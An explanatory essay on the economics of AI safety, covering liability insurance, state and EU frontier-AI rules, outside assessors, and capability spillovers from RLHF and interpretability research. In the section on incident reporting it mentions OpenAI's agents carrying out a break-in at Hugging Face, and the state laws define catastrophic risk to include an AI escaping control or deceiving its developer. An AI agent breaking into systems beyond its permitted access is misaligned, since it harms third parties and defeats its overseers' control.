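Insurance can give a developer a reason to prevent accidents it could not afford, because the insurer pays the damages and charges for the risk in advance. In the liability example, a developer with $250 million skipped a safety filter under strict liability because the filter cost $2 million a year, although the filter would have cut the yearly chance of a $500 million accident from 1% to 0.4%.

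Suppose the developer insures against the full $500 million. Before the insurer's own costs and profit, a fair premium is $5 million a year without the filter and $2 million with it. The filter now saves $3 million and costs $2 million, so the developer buys it. The saving comes every year, even without an accident, so it also matters to managers who expect to leave before one happens.

To set such a premium, the insurer has to estimate the risk. Car insurers can count past accidents, but AI agents have a short record and change quickly. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, report that the length of the tasks agents can complete alone doubles about every four months, so old claims soon become a poor guide. They suggest supplementing claims data with agents' scores on performance tests. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) tries to derive loss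 estimates for insurers from an agent's observed behaviour, where it works and what its customers stand to lose.

The insurer can also refuse to cover customers who lack particular safeguards. Cyber insurers, for example, often require proof of identity beyond a password. Such requirements are useful when an insurer knows that a safeguard helps but can't calculate by how much. The insurer can use inspections to check that customers meet them. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool that covers power plants, employs nuclear engineers to inspect the plants and charges more for those that do badly.

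Finally, the insurer can itself pay for prevention. Once it has sold a policy, it saves money on every accident that doesn't happen. American car insurers fund an institute that crash-tests vehicles, and they lobbied the government to make airbags compulsory.

### Moral hazard and adverse selection

Insurance can also make people less careful, because someone else pays for their accidents. Economists call this moral hazard. If the insurer can't tell whether the filter is running, it charges the same premium either way, and the developer saves $2 million by switching it off.

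Insurers often respond with a deductible, which makes the customer pay the first part of any loss. But with a $100 million deductible, the filter would save the developer only $600,000 a year. The filter would be worth buying only if the deductible exceeded $333 million, which is more than the developer has. The insurer therefore has to require the filter and check that it is running.

Adverse selection happens when customers know more about their own risk than the insurer does. Suppose half of all developers run the filter, but the insurer can't tell which, so it charges everyone the average of $3.5 million. The careful developers expect only $2 million a year in claims, so some of them leave. The remaining customers are riskier, and the premium rises towards $5 million. Insured customers can also be safer than average, because cautious people tend both to buy insurance and to avoid accidents,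 while an overconfident founder may do neither.

Compulsory insurance stops customers from dropping their cover, and it also applies to developers that would otherwise rely on bankruptcy to limit what they pay in damages. Without insurance, the developer with $250 million expects to pay $2.5 million a year in damages. Insurance and the filter together cost $4 million, so it won't buy them unless it has to.

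### When insurers reduce harm

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Cristian Trout asks when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh moral hazard. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, though the company didn't fund the research. He argues that insurers can help most where companies' incentives are poor, which usually means rare catastrophes that hurt strangers. Companies have more incentive to prevent frequent product faults, because customers already punish them for those.

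Trout finds several distortions in the AI industry: the race for market share, safety research that benefits competitors, a shared reputation that one company's accident could ruin, and overconfident founders. Bankruptcy matters less than Trout expected, because private insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company, and Alphabet or Microsoft could pay that without insurance.

Insurers try harder to prevent losses when they have a few large customers, because inspecting a few companies costs less than inspecting many. They also do better when they specialise in one industry or when their customers own them. Clear, strict liability helps as well, because under a negligence rule an insurer can reduce its payouts without making anyone safer, by helping customers defend themselves in court.

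The evidence from other industries broadly fits this account:

- **Pollution.** Insurance appears to reduce rare, severe accidents such as leaks from storage tanks. For routine pollution, studies have found weak benefits or even more pollution.
- **Cars.** Safer drivers were more likely to let insurers monitor them in return for possible discounts, and they became 30% safer still when they did.
- **Nuclear power.** A 1981 study worked out from premiums that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 years of a reactor's operation. The government's estimate was once in 20,000 years. Accident records later showed that the insurers had been closer.
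- **Terrorism.** Before September 11, 2001, American insurers usually covered terrorism at no extra charge. Afterwards, the price of each dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold.

Trout concludes that insurers price dangers fairly well once they have thought of them. But an insurer can price a danger correctly without reducing it. Cyber insurance has been profitable in most years, partly because policies limit or exclude cover for catastrophes, and those profits are weak evidence that customers became more secure. The pollution and driving studies are better evidence on whether insurance makes customers safer, though neither field changes as fast as AI.

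### The case for compulsory catastrophe cover

Trout proposes that governments require the few leading developers to each carry about $2 billion or more of cover for named catastrophes, such as the failure of critical infrastructure. Developers could not meet the requirement through a captive, an insurer they own, because it would do little to correct their optimism.

Private insurers might not sell such policies. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects them to charge 6% to 10% of the sum insured each year for cover of up to a few hundred million dollars, and to refuse much beyond $500 million. At the same rates, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. Trout would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If they failed to, the government would require insurers to create a joint pool.

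A mutual insurer could pay for safety research that no single developer would fund. Suppose a method for detecting dangerous behaviour costs $25 million to develop and would save each of four developers $10 million in expected damages. None of them would develop it alone. A mutual that insured all four would save $40 million in expected claims, so it would pay for the research. Each member would contribute $6.25 million and gain $3.75 million overall.

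Insurers that compete for the same customers have less reason to pay to make them safer, because a rival can then offer those customers a lower premium. A joint pool with no competitors would avoid that problem, but Trout expects a mutual to invest more because its customers receive the savings.

A mutual leads developers to consider how their safety work benefits one another, but they still consider harm to outsiders only as far as the law makes them pay for it. In the four-developer example, harm to outsiders accounted for the larger part of the shortfall.

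Even $2 billion of cover would be small compared with the losses in the worst outcomes. Suppose a developer has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $200 billion catastrophe. The expected harm is $200 million a year, but an insurer that pays at most $2 billion expects to lose only $2 million. A safeguard that halved the chance would reduce expected harm by $100 million a year but lower the fair premium by only $1 million. Any further incentive would have to come from the insurer's requirements, its research, or the developer's own liability above the insured sum.

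Trout acknowledges other limits. Insurers would struggle to tell which AI companies are riskier, and might have to base premiums on something crude, such as the size of the business. That would discourage reckless expansion but wouldn't reward care. A mutual insurer would also be unlikely to fund speculative new kinds of AI that had no bearing on its members' products. Under a negligence rule, a monopoly insurer might even avoid research that raised the standard of care courts expect. Insurance also works poorly for harms that appear decades later or that nobody can trace, and relying on it could slow the growth of governments' own expertise.

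### What insurers sold and excluded in 2026

Businesses can already buy insurance for some AI failures. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 26 policies, amendments and exclusions. Since 2018, the reinsurer Munich Re has backed guarantees that an AI system will keep performing as promised. Armilla, a newer company, offers up to $25 million of liability cover, including for harm caused by facts the AI makes up.

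AIUC offers up to $50 million in cover for failures of AI agents and ties that cover to an audit against its own standard, AIUC-1. This gives customers a direct reason to meet the standard. But AIUC sells policies backed by other insurers, so those insurers bear much of the loss if the standard is too lax.

Many older policies don't mention AI, and insurers call any protection these policies happen to give against AI losses "silent" cover. Rosanes (2026) reports in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* that this omission could leave claims in dispute. Silent cover is also bad for safety, because an insurer that hasn't considered AI charges careful and careless users the same premium.

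Insurers have begun to remove cover for AI. Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies on January 1, 2026. Leung and colleagues report that W. R. Berkley filed a much broader exclusion and that AIG, Great American and Cincinnati Financial filed their own, though the researchers relied on press summaries for some of these filings. *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that by November exclusions were spreading through both general and professional liability policies. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

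An exclusion leaves victims with less money to claim, but it can give a business more reason to choose a safe agent, because the business has to pay for the agent's mistakes itself. This holds at least up to the point where the business would go bankrupt.

The hardest risk to insure is a fault in one AI model that harms many businesses at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance a year of a $10 million claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer expects about ten a year, costing $100 million, and will rarely see more than twenty. If all the businesses use the same model and every claim would come from a single fault in it, the average cost is still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in a year when the fault occurs.

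A failure that affects many insured businesses at once is a realistic worry, because three providers account for more than 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. Leung and colleagues found no publicly advertised product that covers such a failure.

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Armilla's largest liability policy | $25 million |
| AIUC's largest policy | $50 million |
| Compulsory cover that Trout proposes for each leading developer | About $2 billion or more |
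| Most that private insurers could cover for one company, by Trout's estimate | About $20 billion |
| Direct damage in Trout and colleagues' catastrophe scenario | About $100 billion |
| Lost economic output in the worst version of that scenario | Several trillion dollars |

The economic loss in the last row is so large partly because insurers would suddenly withdraw cover, as they did after September 11. Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer policies worth billions by 2030 if they share records of incidents and build models of AI catastrophes. Some of this work is itself a public good, so each insurer would prefer that others pay for it. For the largest risks, Trout and colleagues suggest a developers' mutual, government support, or catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn interest but lose their money if a disaster happens.

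### The nuclear comparison

American electricity companies were at first unwilling to build nuclear plants because they couldn't get affordable insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited their liability, made insurance compulsory and promised government money for larger losses. Insurers pooled their funds in American Nuclear Insurers. In 1975 Congress added a second layer of cover, which requires every operator in the country to contribute if an accident exhausts the compulsory insurance. This shared cover gradually replaced the government's promise.

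The nuclear insurance pool has been profitable, and its ratings of individual plants agree fairly well with those of safety regulators. But the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 happened at an insured plant, four years after operators became liable for one another's accidents. Operators set up an effective body to inspect one another only after the accident, along with a mutual insurer that now uses those inspections to set premiums. Shared liability alone had not been enough, and the regulator's power to revoke licences helped to make the new system work.

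AI developers would find such a system harder to run because they compete for the same customers, which gives them more reason to hide their problems from one another. They can also replace a model within months and run it in thousands of businesses, whereas a reactor stays in one place and changes slowly. Even the nuclear pool's maximum cover has barely grown since 1957, after adjusting for inflation.

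Capping liability makes the risk easier to insure but leaves the public with any harm above the cap. If an accident costs $100 billion and the cap is $20 billion, victims or taxpayers bear the other $80 billion. In the example of the four developers, each would supply 9 units of safety if liable for a fifth of the outside harm, compared with 25 under full liability.

How much a liability cap weakens a company's incentives depends on how much the company could have paid without it. Suppose an accident causes $100 billion of damage and the cap is $20 billion. A developer with $5 billion could pay at most $5 billion with or without the cap, so the cap doesn't reduce what it stands to lose. If the law also requires it to insure up to the cap, its premiums will reflect four times as much harm as it could have paid for itself. A company with $300 billion avoids $80 billion of damages that it could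 have paid. Several leading AI developers are closer to the $300 billion company.

A government could charge developers for the risk above the cap, and charge safer developers less. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the government instead charged nuclear operators essentially flat fees for its indemnity, so operators of safer plants paid no less.

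## How regulation and outside assessment reward safety

Liability and insurance let a developer choose its own precautions and charge it for the remaining risk. A regulator can instead require particular precautions and make them worth taking through fines, a minimum standard for everyone, compulsory disclosure, or licences and contracts that only compliant companies can get.

In the four-developer example, each developer supplies 5 units of safety when left alone. Suppose a government wants 10 from each. Going from 5 to 10 costs a developer 12.5 more than it gets back, so a fine has to exceed 12.5 to work. If the government catches only half of offenders, the fine has to exceed 25.

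A minimum that binds all four developers stops any of them from undercutting the others by skipping precautions. Each also gains 15 from the 15 extra units that the other three supply. Each therefore ends up 2.5 better off, although none would have supplied the extra units alone. The government still has to enforce the rule, because each developer would do best if only the others complied.

Disclosure works through customers and investors. If published test results made buyers pay more for safer models, raising the private return from 4 to 6, each developer would supply 7 units without any fine. Disclosure does much less to reduce harms that buyers don't care about.

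A licence or contract worth more than 12.5 in profit gives a developer the same incentive as a fine of that size. But a licence puts the burden of proof on the developer, which has to show that it complies, whereas a government has to find a breach before it can impose a fine. Contracts can also penalise caution, as Anthropic's dispute with the federal government over military use showed.

### Three American state laws

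California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws on catastrophic risks from AI. The laws cover "frontier" models, which take more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, and put most duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They define a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve an AI helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

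| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Time to report a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Every year |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |

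The California law, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, requires a large developer to publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. With each new model, the developer must summarise its risk assessments. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, and it may not punish safety staff who report serious dangers. The state can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, but the law sets no minimum level of safety, so developers have an incentive to keep their commitments but also to make them modest.

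In all three states, the duty to report covers only critical incidents, which must involve death or injury, a catastrophe, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk. A break-in like the one OpenAI's agents carried out at Hugging Face would probably not count unless it met one of those conditions.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment brought the act close to California's law and cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

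The amended text, introduced in the New York State Senate (2026), also includes a requirement similar to a licence. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the regulator's costs. But the statement covers ownership and contact details, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid share. This gives developers a reason to register but doesn't reward safety. The regulator's power to demand further safety information may matter more.

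Illinois has a similar filing rule and adds audits. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. The auditor gets unredacted documents and reports whether the developer has substantially complied. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a copy of the report, from which it may remove trade secrets and security information.

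The audits give investors, insurers and large customers an outside check on a developer's statements. They also give developers a reason to make their written procedures work in practice. But they test whether a developer followed the law and its own framework, so a developer with a weak framework can pass. A bill introduced in the New York State Senate in May 2026 would bring outside verification to New York too.

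The federal government may override these laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that an executive order of December 11, 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state laws that hinder a "minimally burdensome national standard". The order's stated aim is to avoid 50 conflicting sets of state rules. So far, the states have largely copied one another. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the Illinois law generally follows the other two, apart from the audits.

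In June 2026, a Republican and a Democrat in the House of Representatives proposed overriding state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal attempt to override state AI laws since the executive order. It argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). If EPIC is right, the decision would be left to Congress, where Democrats won both chambers in November.

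The three laws still stood in early December 2026, but the threat weakens them because a developer that expects the audit requirement to disappear before 2028 has little reason to prepare for it. California's law gives way to any federal law that pre-empts it. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal standard instead of its own, but only if that standard requires equivalent audits.

### Europe's rules for general-purpose models

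Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to document them, give information to businesses that build on them, and have a copyright policy. Providers of the most capable models, which the act classes as posing "systemic risk", must also test them, reduce the risks, keep them secure and report serious incidents.

The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that its AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models itself, order changes, and have a model taken off the market. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that it can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

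Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, with extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models. By November, the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had and how they had changed their practices, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the act, had complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post.

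These powers give developers a reason to keep evidence that would satisfy an inspector, though a weaker one if inspections are rare. Uuk describes an open letter whose signatories argue that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check those claims, for example on computing power and test results.

### Eight minutes' revenue

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $128,000 a minute. The largest state fine for a first violation, $1 million, equals about eight minutes of revenue, and $3 million equals about 23 minutes. The EU's maximum fine, 3% of the previous year's turnover, would be about $135 million on Anthropic's 2025 revenue of $4.5 billion. It would be about $2 billion on a full year at the third-quarter rate, or $68 billion. Because the EU uses the previous year's turnover, the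 maximum lags behind the revenue of a company growing this fast.

The state fines are too small to justify much spending on their own. If an Illinois audit cost $5 million, a developer that cared only about the fine would skip the audit and pay at most $1 million the first year and $3 million the next. Bad publicity could cost it more, and so could lawsuits, because a finding that a company broke its own framework might help someone suing it for negligence. The laws themselves give victims little help. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the New York and Illinois laws expressly rule out private suits over violations, while California's lets employees sue over retaliation.

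Losing a market could cost a company more than a fine. If a fifth of that $68 billion came from Europe, a three-month ban would cost Anthropic $3.4 billion in sales, compared with a maximum fine of about $2 billion. The Commission may hesitate to impose a ban, since it would also hurt European businesses that rely on the model.

### How a weak rule can lower safety

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari show in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* that a minimum standard can make products less safe if it applies to the wrong company. In their model, the specialist that adapts a developer's system can also make it safer, and the two companies share the revenue.

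In the simplest version, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. The results below assume the companies split the revenue equally.

| Rule | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
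| Specialist must reach 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| Developer must reach 0.50, specialist 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A requirement of 0.49 lowers safety, even though the product already reaches 0.50 without it. The developer knows that the specialist has to make up any shortfall, so it stops spending on safety. The specialist does all the safety work and barely makes a profit. With these numbers, any requirement between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers safety. Below 0.375 the developer earns more by carrying on as before, and above 0.50 the rule raises safety.

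Safety requirements that apply to both companies can double safety and raise both companies' profits. Without them, each company stops its safety work early because half the revenue from that work goes to the other. Each would do more if it could be sure the other would too, and the law provides that assurance. Laufer and his co-authors suggest this could explain why some companies ask for regulation.

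The backfiring result depends on several assumptions:

- The developer moves first and knows that the specialist will comply.
- The rule binds only the specialist.
- The specialist can replace whatever safety work the developer leaves out.
- The specialist stays in business even when almost all its profit disappears.

The third assumption fits some harms better than others. A travel agency can stop its chatbot from giving bad legal advice, but it can't easily remove a model's knowledge of how to make a virus more dangerous. The effect doesn't appear in Tsoy's model of competing businesses. In Laufer and his co-authors' own model, the range of harmful requirements shrinks as the specialist's share of revenue grows.

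The state laws and the EU's duties for general-purpose models apply to developers, so they avoid the arrangement that backfires. The EU's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, also bind businesses further down the chain. The EU has postponed the first of these rules to December 2027, by which time the developers' duties will already be in force. This order is safer in this model, provided the developers' duties set a real minimum standard.

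### Assessors inside the companies

Developers have also begun to give outside evaluators access voluntarily. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, access similar to that of its employees. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

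OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Under the terms in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

Inviting an assessor is a credible signal of safety only if a careless company would find it too risky. Suppose the invitation brings $50 million in extra profit, and a damaging report costs $200 million. A careful company with a 5% chance of such a report expects to lose $10 million from it, so it invites the assessor. A careless one with a 40% chance expects to lose $80 million, so it doesn't, and buyers can tell the two apart. But if redactions removed three-quarters of damaging findings from published reports, the careless company would expect to lose only $20 million.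 It would also invite the assessor, and buyers would learn nothing from the invitation.

METR's early work at Anthropic gives mixed evidence on how far outside assessment can be trusted. In November, METR said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much its AI research was accelerating. A company with full control over its assessor would be unlikely to have allowed that. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative from METR's own assessment of the acceleration, because that evidence might help other developers speed up. Readers therefore have to take more of METR's conclusion on trust.

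Such reports are probably more useful to governments, insurers and investors than to ordinary customers. A bank choosing a chatbot wants to know how often it will misquote an interest rate, and an assessment of research acceleration doesn't measure that. A developer can also end voluntary access more easily than a compulsory audit.

### Paperwork, large companies and relocation

One objection to rules like these is that they reward paperwork, since a vague framework is easy to write and hard to violate. Audits partly answer this objection because they require companies to demonstrate that their procedures work, while earlier laws only required companies to document them (Cooley, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026). Audits can't make an undemanding framework stricter, but the state laws make it harder to weaken a good one quietly. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies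 that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, when most such commitments were voluntary. Under the state laws, a large developer that materially changes its framework must now publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

Compliance costs can also protect large companies from smaller competitors. If complying costs $5 million a year, that is 1% of revenue for a developer with $500 million and less than 0.01% for one with $68 billion. Frontier developers below the revenue threshold are exempt from the framework and audit requirements, although they still have to publish basic information and report critical incidents. This exemption helps start-ups more than companies just above the threshold. California's legislature acknowledged that it also leaves a gap, writing that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

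Developers would gain little by moving their work elsewhere, as others worry they will, unless they also gave up their customers in the places with these laws. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that the state laws cover any developer whose models are available to users in those states, which means practically every major developer in the world. The EU's rules likewise apply to foreign companies that supply the European market. Moving could still help a company avoid the laws if it builds and uses a model only inside its own laboratories abroad, because the company has no customers to lose and regulators are unlikely to find out about the model.

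## How safety research improves capabilities

Some safety work also makes AI systems more capable, an effect called a capability spillover. More capable systems are easier to sell, so developers need less regulatory pressure to do this work than to do safety work that earns them nothing. In the four-developer example, each developer supplies 5 units of safety when acting alone. If each unit also improved its models enough to earn the developer another 2, it would supply 7.

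A training method that makes a model do what people want usually makes it better at following instructions too. Researchers who work out what happens inside a model may see how to design a better one. A test written for safety experiments can also become a target for the whole industry. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, was meant to help people learn to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Developers now report GPQA scores as evidence of scientific ability.

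Safeguards can also let a company offer a model to more people, as when Anthropic's biology filter let it release Fable 5 sooner. The filter did not make the model more capable, but the extra revenue can help pay for the next model.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The most disputed spillover came from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). After its first stage of training, a language model can only continue text, so it may respond to a question with more questions. In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers and say which they prefer. The developer trains a second model to predict those preferences, then adjusts the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

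Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), tells its history in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He first wrote about the approach in 2015. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people judge its actions and train it on their judgements. He expected simple versions to run into trouble, because people find it hard to evaluate the consequences of an action. But most researchers he spoke to thought human judgements were too expensive to train on, so they weren't interested in the deeper problems. Christiano wanted to remove that objection.

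At OpenAI in 2017, Christiano considered simulating the human judgements, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him to use real people. The first project went surprisingly well, but an early attempt with language models did not. A larger team under Geoffrey Irving finished the first full language project only in 2019. Christiano then took over the team, which refined the method until it seemed ready for products.

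In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. ChatGPT, released that November, also used RLHF and had an estimated 100 million monthly users two months later.

### Did RLHF speed up AI?

A critic commenting on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* argues that RLHF was roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The critic estimates that ChatGPT did as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment, because it started a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's value.

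Christiano replies that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and because the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He thinks a version trained to imitate good conversations would have done about as well. He compares two OpenAI models from 2022, one trained on good examples and the next with RLHF, and finds a real but modest improvement. The critic points instead to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved so erratically in early 2023 that the critic considered it unsellable. If Microsoft trained it without RLHF, as one observer guessed, then RLHF made a large commercial difference. Neither comparison isolates the effect of RLHF, because the models may have differed in other ways.

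The two sides came closer to agreement when they made numerical estimates. The critic put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion would add 2% to 5%. Christiano guessed that an increase of that size might bring human-level AI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. He thought that not releasing ChatGPT at all would have delayed human-level AI by one to four weeks. The critic thought the $10 billion went more directly into advanced AI than most investment did, and should count for three to five times as much.

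Estimating how much safety research sped up AI through ChatGPT requires two more guesses: how much of ChatGPT's impact came from RLHF, and how much of that would have happened without safety researchers. Suppose ChatGPT brought human-level AI forward by four weeks, half of that was due to RLHF, and half of RLHF's contribution would have happened anyway. Safety research then brought human-level AI forward by one week, or by four weeks if the critic is right that the money should count four times as much. Christiano's "wild guess" is that his work from 2017 to 2020 sped up AI by a few tenths of a percent, or a few days in all.

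How much RLHF research sped up capabilities depends largely on whether someone else would have built RLHF anyway. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano argues that John Schulman, whose team he believes built ChatGPT, would have developed it or something equally good. The critic replies that Schulman cared about safety and might have listened to a warning. Another objection is that if RLHF was coming anyway, so were its safety benefits. Christiano answers that doing something sooner or differently still matters, and that people should weigh the harm of an earlier start against the good.

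One benefit, he argues, is that researchers learn more about how a method fails by building it than by arguing about it. More ambitious proposals, such as having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge, also use the same components. He likens slowing AI down by keeping it unhelpful to keeping the tax code painful so that voters will oppose new taxes. Keeping AI unhelpful might also only postpone the progress, which would then come more abruptly. But he concedes that most of the follow-up research didn't work very well with GPT-3, and an early start is worth less if that research has to wait for better models.

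RLHF clearly made language models more useful, but whether it made them more capable is less clear. In OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, the model averaged 73.7% on exams before RLHF and 74.0% after. RLHF mostly made existing abilities easier to use, which is a large part of what customers pay for.

### Interpretability and the case for secrecy

Interpretability research could increase capabilities more directly, because engineers can usually improve a machine more easily once they know how it works. For example, in 2022 researchers at Anthropic described induction heads, parts of a language model that help it continue repeated patterns. If "Mrs Dursley" appears early in a text, they help the model predict "Dursley" the next time it reaches "Mrs". The paper "Hungry Hungry Hippos" then used tasks of this kind to find where an alternative to the standard transformer fell short, and introduced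 an architecture with an added component to fix the weakness.

*Interpretability Externalities Case Study* concludes that this paper and a related one probably won't speed up AI development much, because this type of architecture seems unlikely to become the state of the art. Even so, it takes the episode as proof that understanding AI systems better can also make them more capable. It argues that researchers should keep most good interpretability work unpublished and share it in less risky ways.

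Those who favour publishing reply that the problem is too hard for a few small groups to solve. Publication attracts newcomers and exposes mistakes. Secrecy also reduces the public benefit, since a method for detecting deception can't protect users of a model whose developer has never heard of it. Most advances in AI have also come from trial and error and larger models, with little help from interpretability.

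That record is only mildly reassuring. Interpretability may have done little for capabilities because it has not yet explained very much, in which case better tools would help both safety researchers and everyone else. A few findings may also account for most of the harm. Suppose one paper in 100 greatly advances AI capabilities. A researcher could publish 20 papers and still have an 82% chance of never having written one of these, so a harmless record is weak evidence that the next paper will be harmless.

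A compromise is to show risky results to a small, trusted group first and publish the rest. This seems sensible for a general insight into how to build better networks, but unnecessary for another example of a known mechanism. But it relies on researchers to judge their own work, and they can't take a paper back once it is out.

### Reporting both effects

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) call spillovers "capabilities externalities" and ask safety researchers to measure them. They point out that work toward the same safety goal can produce very different amounts of spillover. For instance, work on truthfulness may make a model more accurate, which is ordinary capabilities research, or more honest, which need not make it more capable. Greater capabilities can also improve safety, since an agent that understands the world better is less likely to do damage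 by accident.

One proposal would have researchers test a method's effect on both safety and general capability, and show that it improves safety by more than ordinary progress would have. Suppose a method raises a model's safety score from 60 to 72 and its capability score from 50 to 62. If ordinary models with a capability score of 62 already score 71 on safety, the method has added only 1 point beyond ordinary progress. A method that raised safety from 60 to 66 without changing capability would have added 6.

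Some researchers object that they need more capable systems to study the dangers. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that many others are already building those systems, so safety researchers can wait and use the results. Christiano's defence of RLHF rests on the opposite judgement, that safety researchers had to build the basic method themselves to make progress on the harder problems.

A before-and-after test also misses indirect effects. Testing RLHF on a single model would not have revealed ChatGPT's effect on investment. Hendrycks and Mazeika's paper includes a questionnaire in which researchers can at least describe such effects. *Representation Engineering* (2023), a paper on reading and controlling a model's internal states that Hendrycks co-wrote, includes a completed copy. One possible harm listed there is that people might worry less about deceptive AI, and developers or countries might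 then race harder. The admission is useful, but it doesn't estimate the size of the effect, and researchers who fill in the questionnaire are judging their own work.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

Ren and colleagues, including Hendrycks and Mazeika, took a different approach. They asked whether more capable models simply do better on safety tests. They first collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and put them on a common scale. They then combined them into one capability score per model:

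capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Each z is the model's result on one test, and each w is that test's weight. Principal component analysis sets the weights so that the models' combined scores are spread as widely as possible. This single score captured about 71% of the variation in the models' results.

Finally, they compared the models' capability ranking with their ranking on each safety test, scoring every test so that higher meant safer. The correlations can range from −100%, when one ranking is the reverse of the other, to 100%, when the two rankings match. They called any correlation below 40% low.

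| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages (used in research on supervising AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives the kind of answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
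| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists attempts to get around its safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harming others in text-based games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
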